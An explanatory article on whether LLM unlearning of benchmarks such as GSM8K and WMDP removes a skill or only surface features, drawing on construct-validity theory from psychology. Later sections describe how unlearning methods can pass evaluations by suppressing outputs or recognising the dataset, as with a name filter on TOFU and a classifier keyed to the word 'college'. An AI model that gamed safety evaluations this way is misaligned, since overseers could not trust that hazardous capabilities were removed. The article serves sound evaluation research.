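# Does unlearning a benchmark remove the skill or only the benchmark's surface features?

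## What it means to unlearn a benchmark

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for changing a trained AI model so that it no longer does something it could do before. The field grew out of privacy law. When a person asks for their data to be deleted, the operator of a model has to remove what the model learned from it. Researchers now also apply unlearning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where the target is often much broader than one person's records, such as a body of knowledge or a skill like elementary mathematics. They usually specify the target with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and then use the model's score on the same benchmark to judge whether the removal succeeded.

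In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues published in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Beth bakes four batches of cookies, two dozen to a batch, and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? The solution takes three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 ÷ 16 = 6. Suppose a model answers 6 before unlearning (the original model) and 9 afterwards (the unlearned model), and now fails most other problems in the set too.

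A model can score low on GSM8K after unlearning for several reasons, which can occur together. It may have lost the skill, in which case it will also fail at division in a recipe or an invoice. It may instead fail only when a problem looks like the dataset, with a named person, a short story containing a few numbers, and a question in the last sentence. Such a model would still split an invoice correctly, because division needs none of these surface features. The skill may also be suppressed, meaning that the model still holds what it needs to reach the answer but no longer produces it, and a little retraining might bring the answer back. Finally, the procedure may have damaged the whole model, so that it can no longer write a sensible paragraph about anything.

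### How unlearning methods work

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to make some measure of error as small as possible. That measure is the loss. Most unlearning methods simply continue the training with a new loss and two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples that keep the rest of its behaviour in place. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, write the common objective as a weighted sum:

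minimise over θ: forget loss(θ) + λ × retain loss(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The forget loss is small when the model does badly on the forget set, as the method defines "badly", and the retain loss is small when the model still does well on the retain set. The weight λ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. If λ is very small, little protects the rest of the model, and if it is very large, the model hardly forgets. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the same objective with an optional third term that penalises moving away from the original parameters. The methods differ mostly in the forget loss.

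Gradient ascent is the simplest of these methods. Ordinary training raises the probability that the model gives to the correct next word. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of each update, so every step makes the forget-set answers less likely. This loss has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the updates can stay just as large on an example the model has already unlearned, so the parameters keep drifting and the output turns to gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse, and it also damages skills that nobody targeted. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports a GSM8K accuracy of 0.2% after gradient ascent on facts about fictitious authors, a forget set with no mathematics in it.

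Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negative preference optimization (NPO). Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and NPO keeps only the worse one, which is the forget-set answer. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to that answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. The loss for one example is (2/β) × log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Each training step is therefore a gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β). This multiplier starts at 1, because r does. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.18 once the answer has become ten times less likely, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as r falls further. NPO therefore changes the model less on examples whose answers it has already made unlikely. The model can still drift towards collapse, but exponentially more slowly than with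 gradient ascent. In the experiment with the fictitious authors, NPO left GSM8K accuracy at 44.1%.

Random-label training trains a model on questions paired with randomly chosen answers. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, used it to study how models forget skills, as distinct from facts. They tested 21 tasks, each reduced to a choice between two answers. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model (trained it further on a small, specific dataset) on the correct answers, then trained it again on the same questions with random answers. A model that has fully learned from the second round of training guesses, and so scores 50%.

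*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which targets a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, rather than its answers. The forget loss pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a meaningless random target, and the retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model. An earlier version, called CUT, used a less arbitrary target based on the difference between the activations for a prompt that casts the model as a novice in a subject and one that casts it as an expert, and pushed in the novice's direction. Both versions can use plain documents as the forget set, without questions and answers.

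### Four benchmarks

GSM8K contains about 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. People wrote the problems by hand and were told to avoid shared templates. Each problem takes two to eight steps and needs little beyond basic arithmetic. It comes with a worked solution in ordinary prose and a final answer, but only the final answer is scored. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer directly, its accuracy was 5.2%, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out the steps. A model that stopped writing out its steps could therefore lose much of its GSM8K score even if it could still do the arithmetic.

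*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder benchmark of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. It has 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing, sorted into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the correct answer, allowing for different ways of writing the same number. The subject labels make MATH convenient for unlearning, since a researcher can put geometry in the forget set and algebra in the retain set.

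The usual small benchmark for programming is MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. It has 974 short Python tasks, each with a description, usually one sentence long, and three test cases. The scoring program runs the model's code and checks that it passes all three. Researchers often use MBPP as a contrast to GSM8K, but the skills they test overlap. In a sample of 100 MBPP tasks, Austin and colleagues judged 58 to be mathematical, such as computing the volume of a sphere. Even a method that perfectly removed elementary mathematics might therefore well lower the MBPP score too.

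WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests knowledge more than skill, but much of the evidence on unlearning methods comes from it. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge without revealing the most sensitive parts, the questions, written by experts, cover topics that precede, neighbor or form a component of the dangerous material. Li and colleagues used documents from the same fields as the forget set (research papers in the case of biology) and kept the questions for the test. With GSM8K, the forget set and the test are usually two parts of one collection, so they resemble each other far more closely.

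### Measuring the loss

A score means little until one knows what guessing would earn. The relative drop takes account of this:

relative drop = (score before − score after) ÷ (score before − chance score)

It is 0 when the score has not moved and 1 when the score has fallen to the level of chance.

The chance score is almost zero for problems with free-form answers, such as those in MATH. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) describes gradient ascent on three MATH subjects, which were geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. Correct answers on 150 problems from these subjects fell from 45 to 22, a relative drop of (45 − 22) ÷ (45 − 0), or 0.51. Correct answers also fell from 77 to 56 out of 200 on the other MATH subjects, a relative drop of 0.27, and from 188 to 172 out of 256 on GSM8K, a relative drop of 0.09. This pattern could come from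 general damage or from a real loss of some skill that geometry shares with algebra. When the experimenters added a retain loss strong enough to preserve the other scores, correct answers on the three targeted subjects fell only from 45 to 44.

Accuracy on four-option questions has to be corrected for guessing, which scores 25% on average. On the biology part of WMDP, CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, so the relative drop is (65.5 − 29.3) ÷ (65.5 − 25), or 0.89. Without the correction, it would be 0.55, close to the drop on MATH, even though Zephyr lost nearly all of its measurable advantage over guessing and the MATH model lost only half. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Zephyr's accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, which is evidence against general damage.

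In their random-label experiments, Zhang and colleagues use the same formula under the name "forget ratio", with a chance score of 50% and the fine-tuned model as the starting point. They point out that a final accuracy of 55% can reflect different amounts of forgetting. The ratio is 0.89 if the model started at 95%, but only 0.17 if it started at 56% and so had almost nothing to forget.

Values above 1 are suspect. As Pal and colleagues note, perfect unlearning on WMDP would leave accuracy at 25%, not at zero. A model that scores well below 25% has either stopped giving answers that the scoring program can read or is avoiding the right answers, which it can do reliably only if it has some way to identify them.

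### Removing data and removing a skill

"Unlearning" can mean removing the influence of particular training examples, as when a court orders a company to delete a set of documents, or removing an ability, wherever it came from. In *Position* (ICML, 2026), Yoon, Jun and No argue that the term "machine unlearning" should cover only the first. Under their definition, a model has unlearned F, a precisely specified part of its training set D, if it is approximately indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on D without F. Most of the methods above do not aim for this. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs and RMU as obfuscation of internal representations, and they describe WMDP as a measure of capability suppression.

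The distinction changes how to interpret a GSM8K score. A large model that had never seen the 7,500 training problems would still have read textbooks, web forums and program code, and could very probably still solve similar problems. If the aim is to remove the influence of the training problems, the unlearned model should therefore keep this ability, and a steep fall in the score is a fault. If the aim is to remove elementary mathematics, a steep fall is the intended result.

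Sometimes the data did produce the ability. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for a competence that plausibly stems from training on F and extends beyond its examples. In their main case, a developer trains a model without permission on mathematical reasoning traces, the written-out working of another company's model. The model gets better at mathematics in general, and the developer later has to unlearn the traces. A model that refuses the questions in that dataset will pass an unlearning test made of those questions, but it can keep all of the general improvement. To detect this, Yoon and colleagues recommend testing the model on mathematics problems from outside the dataset and comparing it with a reference model that never trained on the traces.

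The paper considers several reasonable objections to this strict definition. Retraining a frontier model to obtain the reference is often far too expensive. Many operators only need the model to stop producing certain content and don't care what a different training history would have produced. Yoon and colleagues grant that these practical aims are worth pursuing, and would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each claim states its guarantee and its standard of comparison. When there is no reference model, they suggest using a proxy, such as the last version of the model saved before F entered the training.

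For a skill, there may be no F to leave out. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) limits its definition of unlearning to concepts and behaviours that a well-defined part of the training data accounts for. It excludes general capabilities such as edge detection (finding the outlines of objects in an image), which a model may learn from many different examples. Division is surely similar. A model can learn it from receipts, recipes, football tables and spreadsheet formulas, so a list of every text that contributed would include a large part of the training data, most of which has other uses. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed to the target.

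A forget set for a skill is therefore a proxy that someone chose. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) treats this choice as a separate step, carried out by a "curator" before the unlearning method runs, and its evaluation framework can vary the curator while keeping the method and the model fixed. Most work on skills covers the choice in a sentence. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) use the training problems of GSM8K to represent elementary mathematics and those of MBPP to represent Python coding. Their better method, Key Space Detection, achieved a relative performance drop of more than 80% on the target skill in most of their experiments, and less than 10% on other skills and on MMLU. The method records which region the model's activations occupy on forget-set problems, and when a new question's activations fall in that region,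 it replaces the output with the message "Your query is not valid." It changes no parameters, so the model keeps its ability to divide. Whether the method blocks elementary mathematics or only questions that resemble GSM8K depends on how well 7,500 word problems represent the skill, a property psychologists call construct validity.

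## Defining the skill that the forget set stands for

Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before language models existed. Nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so a psychologist who writes a test for either has to show that the scores reflect it. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked on what a test's author should investigate before publishing it. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, then set out the theory that most later accounts either build on or attack, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

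A construct, in their usage, is an attribute that the tester assumes people have and expects their answers to reflect. Not every test needs one. A teacher who wants to know whether a class can spell the 500 words on a list can test a random 50 and generalize the result to the whole list. The GSM8K test problems represent other problems of the same kind in much the same way. A developer who only wants a model to fail at such problems therefore doesn't need a construct, but one who wants to remove elementary mathematics does, because no list of problems covers all of it.

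### Defining an attribute by its relations

Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from the system of laws in which it occurs, which they call a nomological network. Some of these laws connect constructs with each other, and at least some must connect a construct with something observable. A small network for division might include the laws that anyone who can divide will get 96 ÷ 16 right, split a restaurant bill correctly, and find fractions easier to learn, but may know nothing about French history.

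Their example is an imaginary test X, whose author believes that it measures proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Anxiety could explain this result, but so could academic ambition. Further studies then find that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. These findings make ambition an unlikely explanation. The case for anxiety rests on all the results together, including the very weak correlations with social class and career aims.

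*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned this reasoning into a procedure. Independent measures of the same trait should agree (convergent evidence), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant evidence). Every test score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it, so a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods to separate them.

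In data on schoolchildren from 1934, scores for character traits depended mostly on the method used to measure them. Classmates rated the children's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with the ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy on the word-association test. Across all four traits, ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at 0.10 to 0.16.

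GSM8K also combines a trait (arithmetic) with a method (a short story whose answer is a single number). By Campbell and Fiske's logic, a forget set for arithmetic should present arithmetic in several formats besides this one, and the evaluation should include questions in GSM8K's format that need no arithmetic.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* is the source of the usual names for the two ways a test can miss its construct. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means the scores also depend on something outside the construct. This can make a test too hard, as when a history exam requires so much reading that slow readers fail it, or too easy, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test. Messick holds that all assessments have both faults to some degree.

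Whether an ability is irrelevant to a test depends on how the tested skill is defined. In Messick's example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers had defined a broader construct, "mathematical power", that includes it.

### Validity as an argument

Messick also extended validity from the meaning of a score to the actions people base on it. Michael Kane, another theorist of educational testing, made this manageable by treating validity as an argument that people can write down and check step by step. Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on “Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores”*, names four inferences in Kane's approach: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision rules.

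Suppose a developer says that an unlearned model can no longer do elementary mathematics because its GSM8K score has fallen from 80% to 5%. The scoring inference is that the answers marked wrong were wrong, and not correct answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. Generalization extends the result from these 1,000 test problems to all problems like them, which is fairly safe because the sampling error at a score of 5% is only about 1.4 percentage points either way. Extrapolation extends the result to the mathematics in recipes, invoices and spreadsheets, and the size of the test does nothing to support it. The last inference is from the model's inability to a decision, such as giving the model to pupils who have to do their own sums.

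*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this approach to machine learning. The researcher states the intended inference, lists the conditions that would make it valid, gathers evidence for and against each, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. A developer with only a GSM8K score could honestly say that the model now fails at short arithmetic word problems in English, and a limited forget set is good enough for that claim.

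### Does the attribute have to exist?

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that most of this is irrelevant to validity. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other measures cannot establish this. Among children, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but differences in reading ability don't cause differences in shoe size. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute produces the scores.

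The causal view conflicts with an older theory of what a construct is. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that researchers can at best adopt a construct and can never demonstrate that it is correct, whereas on the causal view a test of something that does not exist cannot be valid. Researchers also disagree about what validity covers. Messick included the consequences of using a test, but Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that support for what a score means and support for what people do with it are incompatible concerns, and that one word should not cover both. Freiesleben and Zezulka try to reconcile the causal and argument-based accounts by saying that the first explains what validity is and the second explains how to establish it.

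For unlearning, the disagreement matters most when the skill is suppressed. If Key Space Detection, the blocking method of Li, Sun and Weng, caught every request for arithmetic, in any form, the model's behaviour would match what a simple network for arithmetic implies for a model without the skill. On the causal view the skill is still there, because the part of the model that produced the answers has not changed. Someone who prefers networks can agree only by adding a law to the network, such as that a model without arithmetic needs a lot of training to learn it.

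### Construct validity in language-model benchmarks

Benchmark designers have mostly worked without any of these theories. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, and 61.2% treated the target as a composite of several abilities. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared their benchmark with similar ones, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

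In the review, Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as an example and consider it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They have more reservations about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, and recommend estimating how much of the difficulty comes from reading comprehension and how much from reasoning. They treat calculation as a separate complication, which the benchmark could remove by letting the model answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates.

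One way to infer abilities from many flawed benchmarks is to use latent factors, which are unobserved quantities that a statistical model estimates from how scores rise and fall together. Psychologists have long used them to study human intelligence. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this method to a public leaderboard of language models. The dominant factor largely reflected the language models' size, because bigger models do better at almost everything. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with some measurement error. This model fitted the data more parsimoniously than the ordinary factor model and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a method based on size and performance trends.

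But even a well-fitting factor describes differences between models. Large models are better than small ones at both long division and French history, so the two scores correlate across a leaderboard. That correlation doesn't imply that removing division from one model would harm its knowledge of history. Unlearning changes one model without changing its size, so it can separate abilities that always appear together on a leaderboard.

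Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for returning to Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks. A researcher would first draw up the network, then write benchmarks for its narrow tasks, and finally check whether the scores correlate as expected. For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from an established theory of human abilities. The tasks include continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms, and the combined score should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Running one language model on dozens of benchmarks is easy, whereas psychologists struggle to test the same people on dozens of constructs.

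Freiesleben acknowledges that this theory's weakness is that it is about people. A child who can solve the problem of Beth's cookies can almost certainly work out 96 ÷ 16 as a separate question, and a teacher would take that for granted. For a language model, that assumption needs testing, especially after unlearning.

### From measuring a skill to removing it

A set of problems can measure a skill well but still make a poor forget set, because a forget set also has to guide how the model changes. Unlearning the problems can lower the model's score on them without removing the skill.

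Suppose that a model solves a GSM8K problem only if it treats the story as a problem to solve, with probability e, and then gets the mathematics right, with probability m. Its score is e × m. In ordinary models e is close to 1, so nearly all the differences in score come from m, and GSM8K is a good measure of mathematical skill. But the forget loss rewards a low product, whichever factor is low. To take invented numbers, a model with e = 0.90 and m = 0.05 scores 4.5%, and so does a model with e = 0.05 and m = 0.90. The second model has kept its mathematical skill, but anyone who interprets its score as they would an ordinary model's will conclude that it has almost none.

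Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar case in schools, taken from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. A test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching that raises pupils' scores also improves their schoolwork, and a poor measure if coaching raises only the scores. Unlearning is like coaching in reverse, and the equivalent of schoolwork is every task outside the benchmark that requires the skill.

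Messick's two faults affect a forget set differently from a test. If a test leaves out part of a skill, its scores do not measure that part, whereas a model may keep a part that the forget set leaves out. Bean and colleagues mention the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose problems use easy numbers because contestants have no calculator. Good results on it would not predict results with large numbers. A forget set made of AIME problems would contain hardly any difficult multiplication. The model might still lose that ability if it multiplies large and small numbers in the same way, but the forget loss does not require this. If the ability survived, a test made of AIME problems would not reveal it.

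Construct-irrelevant variance can cause unlearning to remove the wrong thing. Because GSM8K problems require reading, the procedure can lower the score by damaging the model's reading while leaving its arithmetic intact. Irrelevant easiness, such as having seen the answers before, can also mislead. Models tend to do worse on new problems written to resemble GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign that the originals leaked into the training data. To the extent that the original model was reciting memorised answers, unlearning can lower its score by erasing only those answers. A small amount of irrelevant variance makes test scores slightly less accurate, but it can account for the entire drop under unlearning, because training tends to make whatever change reduces the loss most easily.

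The retain set can block some of these routes. If it contains only encyclopedia articles, a model that stops engaging with short stories is barely penalized. If it also contains stories like Beth's with questions that need no arithmetic, such as who baked the cookies, the same change is penalized heavily. The forget and retain sets therefore define the target together, and a developer who chooses the retain set only to protect general quality leaves part of the definition to chance.

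### Taking a word problem apart

To find each person's share of Beth's cookies, a model has to do at least five things:

- **Read the story**: find the four batches, the two dozen in each and the 16 people.
- **Choose the operations**: recognise that batches call for multiplication and equal shares for division.
- **Calculate**: work out 4 × 2, 8 × 12 and 96 ÷ 16.
- **Chain the steps**: carry the 8 into the second calculation and the 96 into the third.
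- **Format the answer**: give a single number where the scoring program looks for it.

It also has to know that a dozen is 12. If it fails at any one of these, it gets the problem wrong, so small drops in accuracy compound over several steps. Suppose a model gets 98% of single calculations right, its errors are independent, and it does everything else perfectly. It then solves 0.98³, or 94%, of problems with three calculations. If unlearning lowers its accuracy on single calculations to 60%, it solves only 0.60³, or 22%. The relative drop is 0.77 on the story problems and 0.39 on single calculations, even though the damage is the same. A developer comparing story problems with bare sums should therefore use tasks with the same number of steps.

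Which of the five belong to the skill depends on how the skill is defined, and researchers already use GSM8K to measure different things. Bean and colleagues describe its target as multi-step mathematical reasoning, whereas Li, Sun and Weng took it to stand for elementary mathematics. The skill could reasonably be defined as *arithmetic*, the ability to carry out calculations in whatever form they come, or as *problem solving*, the ability to work out which calculations a situation calls for and in what order. Cobbe and colleagues gave their model a calculator, which makes sense if the target is problem solving and calculation errors only get in the way, but not if the target is arithmetic, because the calculator would do the calculations being tested.

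The two definitions lead to different predictions about other tasks. The last column of the table gives the predictions for a model that has lost neither skill but fails at anything that looks like a GSM8K problem.

| Task | Arithmetic removed | Problem solving removed | Only the look of GSM8K affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New story problems like Beth's | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| 96 ÷ 16 on its own | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
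| Solve 3x + 7 = 25 | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Split the total of an invoice, laid out as a table, among 16 departments | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
| Write the expression for Beth's problem without working it out | Unchanged | Falls | Falls |
| Write a Python function that computes each person's share | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |
| Read Beth's story and say how many people share the cookies | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls |
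| Put the steps of a recipe in order | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The first row is the usual test of unlearning, but it cannot distinguish the three cases. A model that fails the story problems but still answers 96 ÷ 16 correctly might be a success for a developer who wanted to remove problem solving, but it is a failure for one who wanted to remove arithmetic. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem in tests of aggressiveness. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid will convince the first that it is not.

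Developers should therefore write down the definition and its predictions before they start. Otherwise, a developer who set out to remove arithmetic and finds that the model can still do bare division can decide that the target was problem solving all along. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise a construct after a failed prediction, for instance by splitting it in two, but require fresh data to test the revision.

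They also list three possible reasons for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was faulty. Unlearning adds a fourth, that the procedure failed to remove the skill. If the model can still do bare division after unlearning, GSM8K may measure problem solving more than arithmetic, or division in stories and division in symbols may be separate abilities in this model. The division test may also have been faulty, perhaps because it let the model use a calculator. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. In unlearning, the procedure deserves at least as much suspicion, because a developer has just trained the model to fail on one particular collection of problems.

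### What if there is no single skill?

This assumes that a model has a single arithmetic skill, and it may not. It could have learned one procedure for story problems and another for spreadsheet formulas, and memorised the multiplication table separately. Freiesleben considers it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study the internals of models have found mechanisms for narrow operations such as addition, but no convincing equivalent for complex capabilities.

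On the causal view, if there is no such attribute, GSM8K cannot measure it and unlearning has nothing to remove. Freiesleben finds this view too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what a model will do, whatever goes on inside it. This is a good defence of measuring a skill, but it helps less with removing one, because unlearning has to act on whatever goes on inside the model.

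Removal is still possible under this objection, but the choice of forget set matters much more. If the model uses one shared procedure for all division, unlearning a few hundred story problems might disable it everywhere. If it has 20 separate procedures and the problems in the forget set use three of them, the other 17 can remain intact.

An intervention can help show which is the case. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Stanley Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain operations but no worse on conventional verbal tests, and concluded that the mazes were a better measure of planning. The same reasoning applies to a model trained to forget only story problems. If the model also gets worse at bare division, equations and invoices, while its reading and general knowledge hold up, the most likely explanation is that these tasks share a procedure with the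 story problems. If it gets worse only at story problems, it may have lost a separate procedure for arithmetic in stories, or it may be reacting to how the stories look. Asking how many people share Beth's cookies helps decide between the two, because a model that has lost only the arithmetic can still answer 16.

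## Checking for shortcuts, keywords and dataset recognition

If most problems in a forget set begin with a first name and end with a "how many" question, a model can learn to fail on problems that fit that pattern without losing any arithmetic. Developers can search the forget set for such features before unlearning, then check whether the unlearning method depends on them.

### Answering with part of the question missing

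A partial-input test removes information needed to answer a question and measures how often a model still answers correctly. For multiple-choice questions, the usual version shows the model only the options. If there are four options and they contain no clues, the model will score about 25%. A much higher score means that the options contain clues, perhaps because the correct answers are worded more fully than the wrong ones.

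WMDP's biology questions can often be answered from the answer options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. To make a stricter version, WMDP-Bio Robust, researchers showed three language models only the options, and the models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%. One model's training cutoff was before the benchmark's release, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain its score. All three models were right on the same 405 questions (31.81% of the total). If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 14%, so they were probably using many of the same clues. The researchers removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868.

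A model can answer correctly from the options alone without using a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose options include a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. But it might also guess from the other options that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for the right reason. To tell these apart, *BenchMarker* has three models answer from the options and then guess the missing question. Another model compares the guess with the original. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models answer correctly but guess the wrong question. The best judge model agreed with human annotators on 82% of items, compared with 64% for labelling every item as sound.

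The paper that introduced WMDP-Bio Robust does not draw this distinction, and the questions it removed do measure knowledge to some extent. It compares two models of the same size, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data without the documents that contained several terms typical of WMDP's biology articles. Filtering lowered accuracy from 73.33% to 49.14% on the 405 removed questions and from 43.20% to 34.68% on the other 868. Measured above the 25% expected from guessing, accuracy fell by 50% and 47%, so the missing knowledge affected both groups about equally. But the filtered model still answered nearly half of the removed questions correctly, although it had read very little about the subject.

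This affects how to interpret a low score after unlearning. The relative drop uses 25% as the score of a model that knows nothing, but the filtered model, which could still use clues, scored 39.91% on the full set. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B to 29.3%. If the right floor for Zephyr is also about 40%, the relative drop is (65.5 − 29.3) ÷ (65.5 − 40), or 1.42, instead of 0.89. The two models were trained differently, so the exact figure means little. Still, a value so far above 1 suggests that CUT not only removed knowledge but also stopped Zephyr from using clues that an otherwise intact model without that knowledge would have used. A developer can show this by reporting separate results for the questions that the original model can answer from the options alone.

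GSM8K has no answer options to test on their own, but a developer can remove other parts of a problem, such as the numbers. If Beth bakes "some batches" and shares them among "some people", nobody can work out the answer, so a model that still answers 6 has probably memorised it. Removing the final question is less conclusive, because a model that is good at arithmetic may guess that the question asks for each person's share. If the original model solves a problem without its numbers, the developer should remove that problem from both the forget set and the test.

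### Items that the model never knew

A forget set can also include things the model never knew and leave out things it did know. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this forget-set misalignment in *Confess What You Know*. They studied it with TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because these authors don't exist, a model knows only what the experimenters teach it about them.

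Kim and colleagues chose 20 authors to unlearn and divided 15 questions about each into three groups of five. They taught the model the answers to the first two groups but not the third. They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent, once with only the first group in the forget set and once with the first and third groups. The table gives the probability the model assigned to the correct answers.

| Facts | Before | After, with only taught facts in the forget set | After, with never-taught facts added |
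|---|---|---|---|
| Taught and in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Taught but left out of the forget set | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Taught, about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first run, the model's recall of the facts left out of the forget set fell about as much as its recall of facts about other authors. Unlearning five facts about a person therefore had almost no effect on five other facts about the same person beyond the general damage. In the second run, using never-taught facts barely improved forgetting of the targeted facts but did much more damage to everything else.

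Kim and colleagues explain both results with gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise it fastest. After one small step of gradient ascent on a forget set F, the loss on any other set of questions D changes by approximately

change in loss on D ≈ η × (g_F · g_D)

Here η is the step size, g_F and g_D are the gradients for the two sets, and the dot product is large when they point in similar directions. The gradient for facts the model had learned barely overlapped with the gradient for facts about other authors, but the overlap was much larger for facts the model had never been taught. With no specific memory to erase, the update for never-taught facts changed parameters that the other facts also relied on.

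It is uncertain whether this carries over from facts to skills. In the earlier gradient-ascent experiment on MATH, the original model solved only 45 of the 150 test problems in the targeted subjects. If the forget set was equally hard, the model could not solve most of it, which may be one reason scores on the other subjects also fell. But even when the model cannot solve a problem, it can carry out most of the steps in the worked solution, so the problem is not entirely new to the model, unlike an invented author's birthday. A developer could test whether the finding carries over by first running the original model on the forget set, then comparing the effect of unlearning all the problems with the effect of unlearning only those it solves.

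### Recognising the dataset

In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that 82% of the 72 papers from 2024 they surveyed evaluated unlearning with one set of questions about what the model should lose and another about what it should keep. The two sets usually have little in common, so a method can score well by detecting which set a question belongs to, without making the model forget anything.

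They demonstrated this on TOFU with a text search. Almost every question or answer in TOFU contains an author's full name. Their filter leaves the model unchanged, but looks for the names of authors the model is supposed to forget and replaces the output with an apology when it finds one. With 10% of the authors marked for forgetting, it blocked 99.7% of the questions about them and none of the others. The one item it missed gave only a last name.

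A trained classifier can depend on a feature that nobody meant to include. Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO) uses a classifier to flag incoming questions and garbles the flagged ones before the model processes them. The standard testing software puts a sentence naming the topic in front of every question. Topics in the retain set, such as "college biology", generally included the word "college", while those in WMDP did not. When Thaker and colleagues deleted this sentence, the accuracy of the classifier in the first version of ECO fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

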